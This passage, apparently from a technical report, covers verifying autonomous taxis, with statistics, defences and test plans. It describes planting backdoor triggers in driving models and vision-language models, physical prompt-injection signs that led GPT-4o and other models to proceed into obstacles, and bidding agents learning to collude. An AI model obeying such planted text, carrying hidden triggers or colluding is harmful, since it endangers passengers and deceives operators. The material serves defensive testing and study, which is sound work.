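A network can satisfy a rule at every moment and still cause a crash, because each of its decisions changes the situation for the next one. To verify a whole manoeuvre, the analyst also needs a model of how the vehicle moves. Reachability analysis starts with a set of possible states, such as distances and speeds, and calculates a set that contains every state the vehicle could reach one step later. The analyst repeats this calculation until the manoeuvre ends and checks that none of the sets includes a collision.

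Suppose the taxi is at least 20 metres from an obstacle and travelling at 9 to 10 metres per second. Suppose also that a verifier has shown that the network brakes at 5 to 6 metres per second squared in all the states below. The calculation uses half-second steps and assumes that the taxi travels through each step at the speed it had when the step began, which slightly overestimates the distance.

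| Time | Shortest possible distance | Possible speed |
|---|---|---|
| **0 s** | 20 m | 9–10 m/s |
| **0.5 s** | 15 m | 6–7.5 m/s |
| **1 s** | 11.25 m | 3–5 m/s |
| **1.5 s** | 8.75 m | 0–2.5 m/s |
| **2 s** | 7.5 m | 0 m/s |

The taxi always stops at least 7.5 metres short. With a more complicated controller, the sets include more and more combinations that cannot occur, as the bound on *y* did, and after many steps one of these may be a collision.

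Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, worked backwards from every state that counts as a near collision, in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation. They computed which states could have led there one second earlier, then ran the networks to check whether they would have given the advice that step required. They repeated this until no earlier states remained or the path reached a point where the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, outside the system's operating range.

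Rounding positions, speeds and headings before feeding them to the networks kept the number of cases finite. The check only requires running a network, so it works for any type or size of network with few inputs. Where the rounded system failed, finer rounding eventually revealed collisions in the original system too.

Bak and Tran found such collisions even though they had assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows advice instantly, and an intruder that flies in a straight line at constant speed. Katz and colleagues had proved that these same early networks behave sensibly when an intruder is directly ahead. Those proofs were correct, but each covered a single recommendation, and avoiding a collision takes a sequence of them. With tighter limits on the aircraft's own speed, Bak and Tran could prove the rounded system safe.

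A barrier certificate avoids calculating every step. It is a function of the state that is zero or positive wherever the vehicle may start, negative in every unsafe state, and unable to go from the first to the second. For the braking taxi, let *d* be the distance to the obstacle and *v* the speed:

*h* = *d* − *v*²/10

The second term is the stopping distance when the taxi brakes at 5 metres per second squared. As long as the taxi brakes at least that hard, its stopping distance shrinks at least as fast as the gap does, so *h* never falls. A taxi that starts 20 metres away at 10 metres per second has *h* = 20 − 10 = 10 and stops with at least 10 metres to spare. The step-by-step calculation gave only 7.5 metres because it overestimated the distance travelled.

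Such a function is hard to find for a complicated vehicle. Engineers can train a second network to act as the certificate and check it with a verifier over the whole range of states. The 2026 competition included 12 such problems, and three tools solved them all, with six proofs and six counterexamples. The networks had at most 4,000 parameters, and the systems had only two to six state variables. Systems of that size can represent a simplified car or drone, but not a junction with a dozen road users.

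### Emergency braking with a camera

In all these examples, the controller receives exact distances and speeds. To verify a network that brakes based on camera images, the analyst also has to know which images the camera could produce in each state.

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) replaces the camera with a second network that generates images from the vehicle's state and a few physical conditions, such as lighting, each with a defined range. The verifier can then treat the image generator, the controller and the vehicle's motion as one system with only a few inputs.

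The procedure divides the possible starting states into cells. It simulates many runs from each cell and marks the whole cell unsafe if any run ends in a crash. For the remaining cells, it calculates the reachable states forwards and splits the problem where the bounds are too loose. If a cell still cannot be proved safe this way, the procedure analyses several steps at once, which takes more computation. Finally, it works backwards from the crash to show that the states reachable halfway through a run cannot lead to it.

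On an emergency braking problem with greyscale images, the procedure either proved each cell of the state space safe or found a crash in it. The best previous verifier had left 38% of the state space undecided. On the colour version, which nobody had verified before, the procedure reached one of these two results for over 80%. Cells with crashes count towards both of the procedure's totals, so neither total is the share of situations in which the vehicle brakes in time.

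The colour result depends on how well the generator imitates the camera. Akinwande and colleagues trained the generator on images from a simulator, so the proof applies to a learned copy of a simulated street. Some of the assumptions are cautious. For example, the analysis lets the lighting change arbitrarily from one step to the next, which is harsher than the lighting on most real streets. But the analysis doesn't include misleading signs or stickers on the lens, so the proof doesn't cover attacks that use them.

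### Pedestrians, ice and very large models

An operator would most like to prove that the taxi always brakes for a pedestrian. That proof would need a precise definition of which images contain a pedestrian. Nobody can write one, which is why the taxi uses a neural network to recognise pedestrians.

Engineers have three partial solutions to this problem. First, they can prove that the network's answer holds under small changes to particular photographs, but the proof doesn't cover the next pedestrian the vehicle meets. The changes are often minute: in the indoor problems of the 2026 competition, the camera moved by around a hundredth of a millimetre. Second, they can use an image generator, which has the weakness described above. Third, they can leave perception out and prove only that the planner brakes *if* it receives a report of a pedestrian ahead. They then have to test separately how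 often perception misses someone. The third approach is probably the most useful for a taxi today, because planners can work with a short list of positions and speeds instead of millions of pixels.

Every proof about a manoeuvre also assumes a model of the world. The braking taxi needed 10 metres to stop at 5 metres per second squared. On ice that allows only 1 metre per second squared, it would need 50 metres and hit the obstacle, even though the proof is correct. Designers usually respond by including a range of road conditions in the model. A wider range makes the result more relevant but harder to prove, and may force the taxi to drive very slowly everywhere. Operators can instead keep the range narrow and have the taxi check the model's assumptions as it drives, for example by estimating the road's grip and slowing down when the estimate falls outside the range.

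Size is the third obstacle. Vision-language driving models can have billions of parameters, while the transformers that were so hard for the 2026 tools to verify had fewer than 80,000. Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues include networks trained this way to recognise ten kinds of object in small photographs. When each pixel could change by up to 2/255, one network labelled 84% of the original images correctly, and the verifier could guarantee the answer for 66%. When the allowed change was 8/255, the verifier could guarantee the answer for only 35%, and a network of the same design labelled only 57% of the original images correctly, which is too inaccurate for a taxi's camera system.

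Verifying a small checker that can overrule the large model is more practical than verifying the model itself. The proof then covers only what the checker controls, such as the distance to the car in front, and not the choice of destination.

A proof applies only to the exact set of weights that was verified. Retraining the network requires a new proof, and so does compressing it to run on the taxi's chip, because a proof for the full-precision weights doesn't automatically cover the compressed version. The operator should therefore file each proof with the digest of the network it covers, the set of inputs, the assumptions about the vehicle, and the list of cases the verifier could not settle.

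### What miles without a failure can show

When a system is too large for proof, developers use statistics instead. Let *p* be the chance of a fatal crash per mile. If miles are independent, the chance of driving *n* miles without a fatal crash is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−*pn*), which drops to 5% when *pn* is about 3. After *n* miles without a fatal crash, the developer can therefore claim with 95% confidence that *p* is below about 3/*n*.

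RAND, an American research institute, gives 32,719 road deaths in the United States in 2013, over nearly 3 trillion miles. That is about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that a fleet is no worse, the developer needs

*n* = 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A fleet of 1,000 taxis that each drive 200 miles a day would take nearly four years. A single death during that time would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, even if the taxi was not to blame. Strictly speaking, a major software update restarts the count, because the earlier miles belong to a different system.

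Less severe events are more frequent, so comparing their rates with those of human drivers takes fewer miles. Human drivers cause about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would match them. Waymo publishes a comparison of this kind and, by its own count, its cars had 10 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, compared with 262 expected from the human benchmark, and 5 with pedestrians, compared with 66 expected. These large differences are good evidence of how the cars perform in ordinary traffic in the places where they drive.

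Test miles are much weaker evidence about attacks than about chance failures. The 3/*n* bound applies to inputs that arrive by chance, as often as the test fleet met them. An attacker looks for a rare input that works and shows it to the taxi on purpose. If no one put up a particular deceptive sign during 275 million miles of testing, the test record has no information about that sign, which might divert the taxi every time.

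Even a flaw that occurs naturally can go undetected. Suppose one camera image in a trillion makes the taxi turn off its route. At an average of 30 miles per hour and ten images per second, 275 million miles produce about 330 billion images. The chance that none of them triggers the flaw is e^(−0.33), or 72%. An attacker who finds such an image can print it and trigger the flaw deliberately the same day.

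A proof is stronger than the mileage record here because it covers every input in the set, including any an attacker would choose, however clever or patient he is. It gives no more assurance than the mileage record about inputs outside the set, and a planted trigger, such as a sticker of a certain shape, will usually be one of those.

Hostile testing can find some bad inputs, but failing to find any is weak evidence that none exist. One problem set in the 2026 competition contained counterexamples designed to be hard for standard attacks to find. A simple tool that relied on such an attack found none, while the winner found 45.

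## Testing for hidden triggers and deceptive inputs

Engineers who run a hostile test need to find out whether someone planted a hidden trigger in the taxi's driving model during training, and whether someone on the street can manipulate the model even if nobody has tampered with it.

Attestation detects neither hidden triggers nor vulnerability to deceptive inputs. The two problems look the same from outside but need different remedies. If a model has a planted trigger, every operator using a copy has to replace it. If an uncompromised model follows a deceptive sign, it needs better safeguards, and another uncompromised model might follow the same sign.

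### Triggers planted in driving models

An attacker can plant a trigger by altering a small share of the training data. Many people have the opportunity to do this because developers buy labels from contractors, download public recordings and build on other people's models. Three research groups have planted triggers this way in experimental driving systems.

In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) used the movements of other cars as the trigger. They assumed a dishonest labelling contractor who could change the training records but didn't know how the developer would train the model. On the road, the attacker's cars drive in a set pattern around the victim, such as passing it at the same moment, which makes it swerve left or brake hard. The pattern looks like ordinary traffic to a bystander.

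Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving*, attacked a model that answers questions about driving scenes. Their trigger combines graffiti on a wall with a question in a language other than the usual English. When both are present, the model gives the attacker's answer.

*BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026) describes an attack on a world model, a network that predicts what the camera will see next so that the planner can react early. The trigger is an oncoming delivery rider dressed in yellow. When the rider appears, the poisoned model predicts an empty road. The planner, a separate module trained only on clean data, relies on that prediction and keeps the vehicle moving.

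| | Chen and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Shuai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Two cars passing at once | Graffiti and a question in another language | Oncoming rider in yellow |
| **Altered training data** | 10% | 2.5%, 5% or 10% | 2.5% or 5% |
| **Success** | 100% of trips failed | 75%, 95% and 100% on the larger of two models | Rider missing from the prediction and no braking in 70% and 86% of cases |
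| **Normal performance** | No failures on easy maps; 33% on hard maps, against 18% for an unpoisoned model | Some language scores rose and others fell slightly | No loss measured |
| **Defences tried** | Two | None | None |

In the table, the poisoning clearly damaged normal driving only on the hard maps. An operator might still not notice the damage, because it has no unpoisoned copy of the model for comparison.

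Chen and colleagues tried two defences during training. Smoothing recorded vehicle paths reduced failed trips from 100% to between 21% and 31% when the planted action was braking, but all trips still failed when it was a left turn. Limiting how much any single example can influence the model did not reduce failures.

None of these success rates applies directly to a taxi. The cars in the traffic study received exact positions from a simulator, and real sensors would detect the pattern less clearly. Shuai and colleagues checked only the path that the planner proposed, so their 86% is not a collision rate.

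The graffiti result depends mostly on the language of the question. Averaged over the three shares of altered data, a question in another language worked on the larger model 95% of the time without graffiti, while graffiti alone worked 12% of the time. If the taxi's own software writes the questions, a vandal controls only the graffiti, which is the weaker part of the trigger. Before averaging, the success rates are all multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 triggered test cases per setting. With so few cases, the true rate behind a reported 100% could plausibly be 90%.

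Testers sometimes get a hint from inputs that resemble the trigger. The poisoned world model also ignored a rider in blue in 25% of cases and a yellow bicycle in 31%, while an unpoisoned model ignored the rider in yellow in 12.5%. Testers who tried many kinds of cyclist might notice this without ever using the exact trigger. However, a careful attacker can remove most such hints. In the traffic study, patterns similar to the trigger caused 78% to 100% of trips to fail. After the attackers trained the model to ignore those patterns, they caused only 0% to 13% of trips to fail.

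Testing every possible trigger is impractical when a trigger can combine several features. Suppose a simulator can show the model 1,000 kinds of object, and each scene takes one second to test. Testing each object alone takes about 17 minutes, testing every pair takes about six days, and testing every group of three takes more than five years. More computers would help, but the trigger may also depend on colour, position or timing, which further multiplies the number of scenes.

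### Detecting a trigger in a robot arm

*When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (Syeda and Elmahallawy, 2026) compares several ways of detecting triggers. The study is about a robot arm that sorts cubes and moves objects, so its numbers don't apply to driving. But it is useful to a taxi operator because it shows how differently detection methods can perform on the same poisoned model.

The researchers altered 20% of the demonstrations used to train the robot arm and built three kinds of trigger. The first combines a reading of the arm's position with a faint pattern in the camera image. The second combines the position reading with a code word in the instruction, and the third requires the position reading, the pattern and the code word. In the two triggers that use a code word, a different word switches the attack off even when the rest of the trigger is present. These two triggers worked in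 63% to 71% of cases and never went off on clean inputs.

| Check | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Input filter** | Disturbs the input and looks for an output that stays suspiciously constant | Missed all three triggers |
| **Outlier detection** | Looks for individual actions that differ from the rest | Flagged 1–18% of actions for the switchable triggers, against 96–98% for an earlier attack |
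| **Repeated probing** | Runs the same suspicious input again to see whether the bad action recurs | Exposed both switchable triggers on both tasks, and the other trigger on one task |
| **Comparison of actions** | Compares the overall pattern of actions with normal operation | Exposed all three triggers |

Repeated probing worked because the researchers already had an input that contained the trigger. Engineers who test a new model don't have one, so they can't use this method until they find a suspicious input some other way. The method may also fail on larger models. Syeda and Elmahallawy report that on a model with 7 billion parameters, their attacks evaded the input filter and the comparison of actions. In one passage, they claim that the attacks evaded repeated probing too.

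Investigators of the diverted taxi are better placed, because the taxi may have recorded the input. They can replay the camera and sensor data from the minutes before the detour:

1. They run the recording through the approved model several times. If the model never chooses the detour, the cause probably lies elsewhere, for example in a command.
2. If it does choose the detour, they edit out one object at a time (a sign, a cyclist, a passing car) until it stops doing so.
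3. They show the same scene to a model that another team trained on different data.

If the taxi's model and a trusted model both turn because of the same sign, the sign itself is probably deceptive. If only the taxi's model turns, and the cause is something irrelevant such as graffiti, a planted trigger becomes more likely. The result still isn't proof, since uncompromised models also differ in which signs they misread. The method doesn't work if the taxi kept only a summary of what its cameras recorded.

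### The limits of detection

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved, for two kinds of tester, that a dishonest trainer can plant a trigger that no practical test will find. Better detectors therefore won't solve the problem in every case.

In one case, the tester can test the model on any number of inputs but cannot see its weights. If secure digital signatures exist, as nearly all cryptographers believe, the trainer can alter any classifier so that no tester with realistic computing power will find even one input on which the altered and original versions disagree. With a secret key, the trainer can change the altered model's answer for any input by modifying that input slightly. Roughly speaking, the model misbehaves only when the input contains a valid signature, which a tester has almost no chance of producing by accident.

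In the other case, the tester can also see all the weights and the training data. This result needs a stronger assumption, that certain lattice problems are hard to solve. It also covers only simple models in which the trainer sets one layer at random and learns the rest. The trainer cheats by choosing numbers for that layer that only look random. The 2022 proof doesn't extend this result to the deep networks that drive cars, so inspecting their weights may still be worthwhile.

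Both results assume that the attacker trains the model. The contractor in the traffic study could change only the data, and the theorem doesn't show that someone in that position can plant an undetectable trigger. A manufacturer therefore avoids the situation in the theorem if it trains its own model on data of known origin, with random numbers that no employee can choose, but the operator still has to trust the manufacturer.

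Retraining may not remove a trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues also showed that a trainer can make one survive the usual method of further training. Starting again from random weights would remove the trigger, but the developer would have to repeat the entire training process, and the trigger would return if it came from the data and the developer reused that data.

An operator might also neutralise a trigger without finding it, for example by running the model on several copies of each camera image, each with random noise added, and using the most common answer. This can disrupt a trigger that depends on tiny changes to pixels, but a trigger such as a yellow rider would still be visible through the noise.

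In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved that removal without detection is possible for tasks with a simple mathematical structure. Suppose the correct answer is a linear function *f* with *f*(0) = 0. Instead of asking the model for *f*(*x*), the operator picks a random *r* and calculates

*f*(*x*) = *f*(*x* + *r*) − *f*(*r*)

The model then receives only *x* + *r* and *r*. With a suitable choice of *r*, each looks random, so neither is likely to contain the trigger. A model that is right on nearly all random inputs will therefore give the right answer for *x*. Nobody knows of such a structure in the task of driving through a city, where a random change to the scene usually produces nonsense.

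### Patches and false laser echoes

An attacker who can't reach the training data can still change what the taxi senses. A forged satellite signal can give it a false position, and other attacks can distort its view of the road. Burbano and colleagues list road markings that mislead lane detection, printed 3D objects that confuse perception, and false signals sent to a lidar, the laser scanner that measures distances. These signals can make the lidar detect an obstacle on an empty road, which might cause the taxi to stop suddenly.

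An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that makes a neural network misread a scene, although a human sees only a strange picture. A patch's effect depends on distance, viewing angle and light, so one that works in a photograph may fail as the taxi approaches it. Testers should print the patches and drive the taxi past them. They should also check whether the taxi detects disagreements between its sensors, since a pattern that fools the camera usually has no effect on radar.

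### Signs that give orders

In visual prompt injection, an attacker places human-readable text in a scene, and a vision-language model treats it as an instruction. The attack matters mainly for newer systems that reason in language, because an ordinary neural network that only labels objects in camera images does not follow written instructions.

In CHAI, the study with the "Proceed" sign, Burbano and colleagues also attacked two research agents other than DriveLM. They report success rates of up to 95.5% for a drone that tracks a described object, 72.8% for a drone that chooses a landing site, and 81.8% for DriveLM. The 95.5% figure needs some caution because their detailed tracking results reach only 92.5%.

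The study also tested the signs on images that weren't used to design them. This is closer to a real attack, in which the attacker doesn't know exactly what the camera will see. The table shows how often two models gave the answer the attacker wanted.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Drone landing** | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
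| **Object tracking** | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |
| **DriveLM** | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |

The columns without a sign matter because a model can make the mistake the attacker wants even when no sign is present. On DriveLM, InternVL made that mistake in a third of cases without the sign, and adding the sign raised the rate by only 18 percentage points.

Burbano and colleagues then put printed signs in front of a small robotic car. Another robot blocked its path, so the right decision was to stop. GPT-4o told the car to proceed in 88% of cases when the sign was on the obstacle and in 93% when it was beside the path, compared with 4% without a sign. The corresponding rates for InternVL were 54%, 42% and 17%. One of GPT-4o's explanations included the risk of a collision, but still justified moving forward on the grounds that the sign suggested it was safe.

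Signs also worked in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English, so people nearby might not understand a sign's instructions to the taxi. In one test, GPT-4o followed the attacker's sign and recommended a left turn even though a real stop sign was in view. In a flight simulator, a sign diverted the drone to a roof covered in debris in 92% of flights. Without the sign, the drone always chose the clear roof.

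An attacker doesn't need to know what the vehicle has been asked to do, so someone who wants to divert a taxi would not need to know its destination. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who never interacts with the target system and doesn't know its user's request. It reports success rates of 70% to 98% in simulation across ten models, and more than 80% on a real ground vehicle under varying distance, light and motion blur. The tasks included question answering, planning and navigation.

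### Separating genuine signs from planted text

As the three "TURN RIGHT" signs showed, a taxi can't ignore all text. Burbano and colleagues point out that requiring signs to prove their origin works only where the vehicle knows everyone who may give it instructions. That might be possible in a private depot, but not on a public street.

Chang and colleagues propose a defence that splits the decision into three model calls. The first call lists all the text and symbols in view. The second compares them with the user's instruction and a set of safety rules, then labels them helpful or misleading. The third plans the action, using the text only if the label is "helpful".

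Chang and colleagues measured this mainly on a program that edits pictures, where a genuine notice might be a copyright warning and a deceptive one might be an instruction to make a different edit. The table shows how often each model followed each kind of text before and after they added the defence.

| Model | Deceptive, before | Deceptive, after | Genuine, before | Genuine, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
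| **GPT-4o** | 8.0% | 0.7% | 65.0% | 99.0% |
| **GPT-5** | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.7% | 97.0% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 5.5% | 0.7% | 45.3% | 100.0% |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | 11.5% | 3.3% | 9.3% | 98.0% |
| **Qwen2.5-VL** | 1.5% | 0.7% | 2.0% | 90.0% |
| **InternVL3** | 3.0% | 2.3% | 5.0% | 91.0% |
| **DeepSeek-VL** | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 38.0% |

With the defence, the four top commercial models ignored between 0% and 3% of genuine notices. Qwen and InternVL ignored about 10%, and DeepSeek ignored 62%. When the notices also contained distracting text, such as a false claim that the task was already complete, the defended GPT-4o ignored up to 19% of genuine notices and followed up to 5% of deceptive ones. A filter that treated all text as an attack blocked every notice, both genuine and deceptive.

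Before the defence, GPT-5 followed no deceptive text, but it also ignored 96% of genuine notices. It would still have received a perfect score on a test that used only deceptive signs. The models in the table date from 2024 and 2025, so an operator has to repeat both measurements on the version it uses.

The evidence for driving is thin. In Chang and colleagues' examples, which use edited street scenes, an unprotected model followed a billboard that read "TURN RIGHT" and drove past a "Road Closed" sign, while the defended model responded correctly to both. These examples show that the method can work in street scenes, but not how often it does. The method's two extra calls also add delay. If each took half a second, a taxi at 50 km/h would travel another 14 metres before the system made a decision.

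A more basic weakness is that the defence checks whether a sign makes sense, but not who put it up. An attacker who wanted to divert the taxi could copy a normal road closure sign, and the defended model would probably follow it, as would most human drivers. The operator could compare the sign with the road authority's list of closures, but emergency closures may not be on it yet. A sensible response to an unlisted closure is to stop or take a short detour, and to report the sign before taking a longer one.

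### A test plan

The operator first writes a threat model, which lists the attackers the test covers and what each can do. For the taxi, the list might include a labelling contractor who can change 5% of the training clips, a pedestrian with a printed sign, and someone driving a car nearby. The threat model should also name the attackers the test can't cover, such as a dishonest manufacturer. A theorem by Goldwasser and colleagues shows that a clean test result would prove little in that case, so the operator needs other evidence, such as records of how the manufacturer trained the model. Spoken attempts to persuade the in-car assistant need a separate test.

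**Held-out triggers.** Testers can measure how well they find triggers by having a second team plant different triggers in copies of the driving model, mix these with clean copies and keep the details secret. The testers then try to identify the poisoned copies. Finding the trigger in all of 10 poisoned copies is limited evidence, since a method that finds only 74% of triggers would do so 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). Showing with 95% confidence that a method finds at least 95% of triggers takes 59 successes out of 59. Testers can also use the clean copies to measure how often they raise a false alarm. The results apply only to triggers similar to those the second team planted.

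Keeping the test signs secret from the engineers who tune a defence is also useful, because engineers who know the signs may train the model to reject only those signs. The second team should therefore choose new wording, languages, colours and positions.

**Physical trials.** The testers print the signs and patches, then drive the complete taxi past them on a closed track, with dummies instead of pedestrians. They vary the distance, angle, speed, light and weather. Each trial needs a control run without the sign or patch, so that the testers don't blame it for mistakes the model makes anyway. Using the whole taxi also shows whether another part of the system prevents the harm, such as a separate braking system that stops the vehicle even when the model's output is to drive on.

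The operator should set the pass criterion before seeing any results, and it needs at least two parts, one for deceptive signs and one for genuine signs. For deceptive signs, the rule might be no dangerous manoeuvre and no unauthorised detour in 300 trials, which gives 95% confidence that the rate of such failures is below 1% for signs of the kind tested. For genuine signs, the rule might be that the taxi obeys every one in another 300 trials. The set-ups in each group of 300 have to differ, because 300 runs past the same sign mainly test the response to that sign.

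However, an attacker will keep adjusting a sign until it works, rather than pick one at random. In CHAI's landing task, badly chosen words succeeded 6% of the time even in the best colours, better words in plain black and white 26%, and better words in the best colours 73%. The plan should therefore also give skilled testers a fixed period, perhaps two weeks, to attack the defended taxi and learn from each failed attempt. The taxi fails if they find any sign that repeatedly diverts it.

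The operator has to repeat the tests after any change to the model's weights, its standing instructions or its cameras. A taxi that fails only the tests with deceptive signs may still be usable if the operator prevents its language model from changing the route based on text alone.

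## Limiting what the vehicle may negotiate

A taxi that ignores every deceptive sign can still leave its route because of a genuine offer. If its software can make deals with other vehicles or companies, the operator has to decide beforehand which deals it may make. A signature shows who made an offer, and attestation shows which software accepted it, but neither shows whether the taxi was allowed to accept.

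### Permitted deals and corrupt ones

Vehicles have good reasons to negotiate. Two cars that reach a merge at the same moment have to agree which goes first. Lorries can drive close together in a platoon to reduce air resistance, and those behind can pay the leader because it saves the least fuel. A late ship might swap berth times with another, and a cargo drone might accept a later airspace slot for a discount.

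These deals are legitimate when each vehicle gives up only what its principals have put on offer, and corrupt otherwise. The berth deal is legitimate if the ship's owner permits swaps and the port agrees, but corrupt if the port's scheduling software takes a fee to push back a third ship without its owner's knowledge.

The same offer can be legitimate on one trip and corrupt on another. If an empty taxi sells its place in a queue for 50 cents, its company loses some time and gets the money. If the taxi is carrying a passenger, the company still gets the 50 cents but the passenger has to wait, so the deal needs the passenger's agreement. Some things, such as a pedestrian's right of way, are not the company's or the passenger's to sell.

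### How a side payment defeats an auction

Researchers have studied selling right of way at junctions. *Online Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Traffic Intersection Auctions* (2020) traces the idea to designs in which a computer at the junction gives approaching vehicles reservations, often in order of arrival. *A Market-Inspired Approach for Intersection Management in Urban Road Traffic Networks* (2014) proposes giving the reservations to the vehicles that value them most. *Agreement Technologies for Coordination in Smart Cities* (2024) describes a version in which the junction is a grid of small spaces and each vehicle bids for the set of spaces and times its path requires.

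In the simplest case, a taxi and a delivery van bid for one slot. Going first is worth 5 cents to the taxi's passenger and 3 cents to the van's owner. *Game Theoretic Application to Intersection Management* (2023) defines a second-price auction as one with sealed bids, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If both bid honestly, the taxi goes first and pays 3 cents, so its passenger gains 2 cents.

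Neither bidder can gain by lying on its own. The taxi pays 3 for any bid above 3 and loses the slot if it bids less. The van can win only by bidding more than 5, and it would then pay 5 for a slot worth 3 to it.

If the van agrees to bid 0, the taxi wins and pays the junction nothing. The two can then share the 3 cents they save.

| | Goes first | Junction receives | Taxi's side gains | Van's owner gains |
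|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Honest bids** | Taxi | 3 | Passenger 2 | 0 |
| **Taxi pays the van 1.5 to bid 0** | Taxi | 0 | Passenger 3.5 | 1.5 |
| **Van pays the taxi company 1 to bid 0** | Van | 0 | Passenger 0, company 1 | 2 |

In the second row, the vehicle that values the slot most still goes first, and only the road authority loses. The third row is worse for the passenger, who gives up a gain of 2 so that the company can earn 1. The company finds this deal attractive only because it takes the money while the passenger waits.

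A minimum price reduces the incentive to collude. If the junction charged at least 2 cents, the colluders in the second row would save 1 cent instead of 3. But if the minimum is more than most drivers would pay, the junction gets no bids and needs another rule for who goes first.

Collusion can also work without any payment. When several vehicles can cross together, designers often use the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which charges each winner for the loss its presence causes the others. Suppose two vans can cross at the same time, but the taxi's path conflicts with both. The slot is worth 5 to the taxi, 3 to one van and 1 to the other. With honest bids, the taxi wins by 5 to 4 and pays 4. If both vans bid 10, they win and pay nothing, because either bid alone would have beaten the taxi's. The junction's log would contain the vans' validly signed bids but no evidence of an agreement.

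Bidding software may learn to collude without exchanging messages. *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (2022) reports simulations in which learning algorithms bid against each other repeatedly. When winners paid their own bids, pairs of algorithms settled on low bids of about 0.3 on average, although they would have profited most at 0.05. In second-price auctions, they kept bidding competitively. The result is relevant to the junction design in *Legal and ethical implications of applications based on agreement technologies* (2024), where the winner pays its own bid. A second-price rule would probably reduce this drift towards low bids, but it wouldn't stop the van and the taxi from making an explicit deal.

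Auctions can be designed to resist collusion, but the buyer pays more. *Is Collusion-Proof Procurement Expensive?* (2015) estimates that a modified second-price auction would have cost California 1.6% to 5% more for highway construction contracts. A construction tender can take weeks, though, while an auction at a junction has to finish before the cars arrive.

Bidding can also be unfair even if everyone bids honestly, because a bid measures wealth as well as urgency. *Agreement Technologies for Coordination in Smart Cities* justifies bidding with the example of a business person on the way to a meeting, who is likely to mind a delay more than a student out for leisure. But a nurse late for a shift may bid less than a rich man out for a drive. The design in *Legal and ethical implications* makes the unfairness worse, since its minimum price rises with demand and has no upper limit, and the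 junction's manager keeps a profit. Giving every vehicle the same number of credits each month would be fairer, but a company with a thousand taxis could pool its credits, and people would soon sell theirs for cash.

All these traffic auctions are theoretical or simulated. *Coordination of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) notes that vehicles must accept waiting when they lose. The auctions' safety depends on this, but an auction can't enforce it, so the taxi's emergency braking has to work the same way whoever won.

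### Threats against a vehicle that always yields

Someone can also influence the taxi by stepping in front of it. Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, analyses this as a game of chicken at a crosswalk, in which each side wants the other to give way and neither wants a collision.

A simplified version shows why a cautious car loses. Let *g* be what a pedestrian gains by not waiting, *L* the loss from being hit, and *p* the chance that the car fails to stop. Crossing is worthwhile when

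(1 − *p*)*g* > *pL*, or *p* < *g*/(*g* + *L*)

If being hit is a million times worse than waiting, the pedestrian should cross only when *p* is below about one in a million. Few human drivers are that reliable, so people wait. If everyone knows a car will stop, *p* is practically zero and people can always cross. According to a summary by UC Santa Cruz, Millard-Ball's university, he concludes that pedestrians could act "with impunity" and that the resulting delays might slow the adoption of driverless cars. In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), he imagines Manhattan gridlocked by 2050 for this reason.

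This result comes from a model rather than a measurement. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* points out that it applies only if people can tell which cars are driverless. That was a serious limitation in theory, but it hardly matters for today's robotaxis, which have conspicuous sensors on the roof.

The field evidence consists of individual incidents and doesn't show how often they occur. Activists in San Francisco disabled robotaxis with traffic cones, although the operator Cruise said they had little effect on its fleet (Fortune, 2023). In 2024, two men stood in front of a Waymo car and demanded the phone number of the woman inside, according to KQED. After she pressed the support button, the company called her and asked whether she needed the police, and she said no, according to a press account in the AI Incident Database.

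Later cases were more violent. *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (Griffith) describes a man who punched the windows of a Waymo car in San Francisco for about six minutes and threatened to kill its three passengers. Waymo's support staff told the passengers they would not direct the car away while someone was standing nearby. The car drove off when cheering bystanders distracted the man and he moved away. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports an attack in May in which two vandals shattered the windscreen. The passenger said that for about ten minutes he could neither sound the horn nor get support staff to move the car.

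A vehicle could follow a fixed policy of refusing every demand, even when the passenger is at risk. The argument for this policy is that robbers have less reason to target a taxi if they know that no threat will make it unlock its doors or change its destination. They cannot be sure that a human driver would refuse. SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) reports that one rider whose car was surrounded by five people told the New York Times that he felt safer without a driver, partly because a driver might have panicked and pressed him to hand over his wallet.

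The argument against refusing to give in to threats is that passengers may be harmed when deterrence fails. The man who punched the windows wasn't asking for anything, so a reputation for refusing would not have deterred him. Other attackers may not know about the policy or may doubt it. If a fleet that gives in faces 100 threats a year with an average harm of 1, the total harm is 100. If refusing cuts the number of threats to 30 but raises the average harm to 5, the total is 150 and passengers are worse off. If the average harm rises only to 3, the total is 90 and the policy reduces harm. Operators would need real figures for both effects to settle the question, and there are too few known incidents to estimate them.

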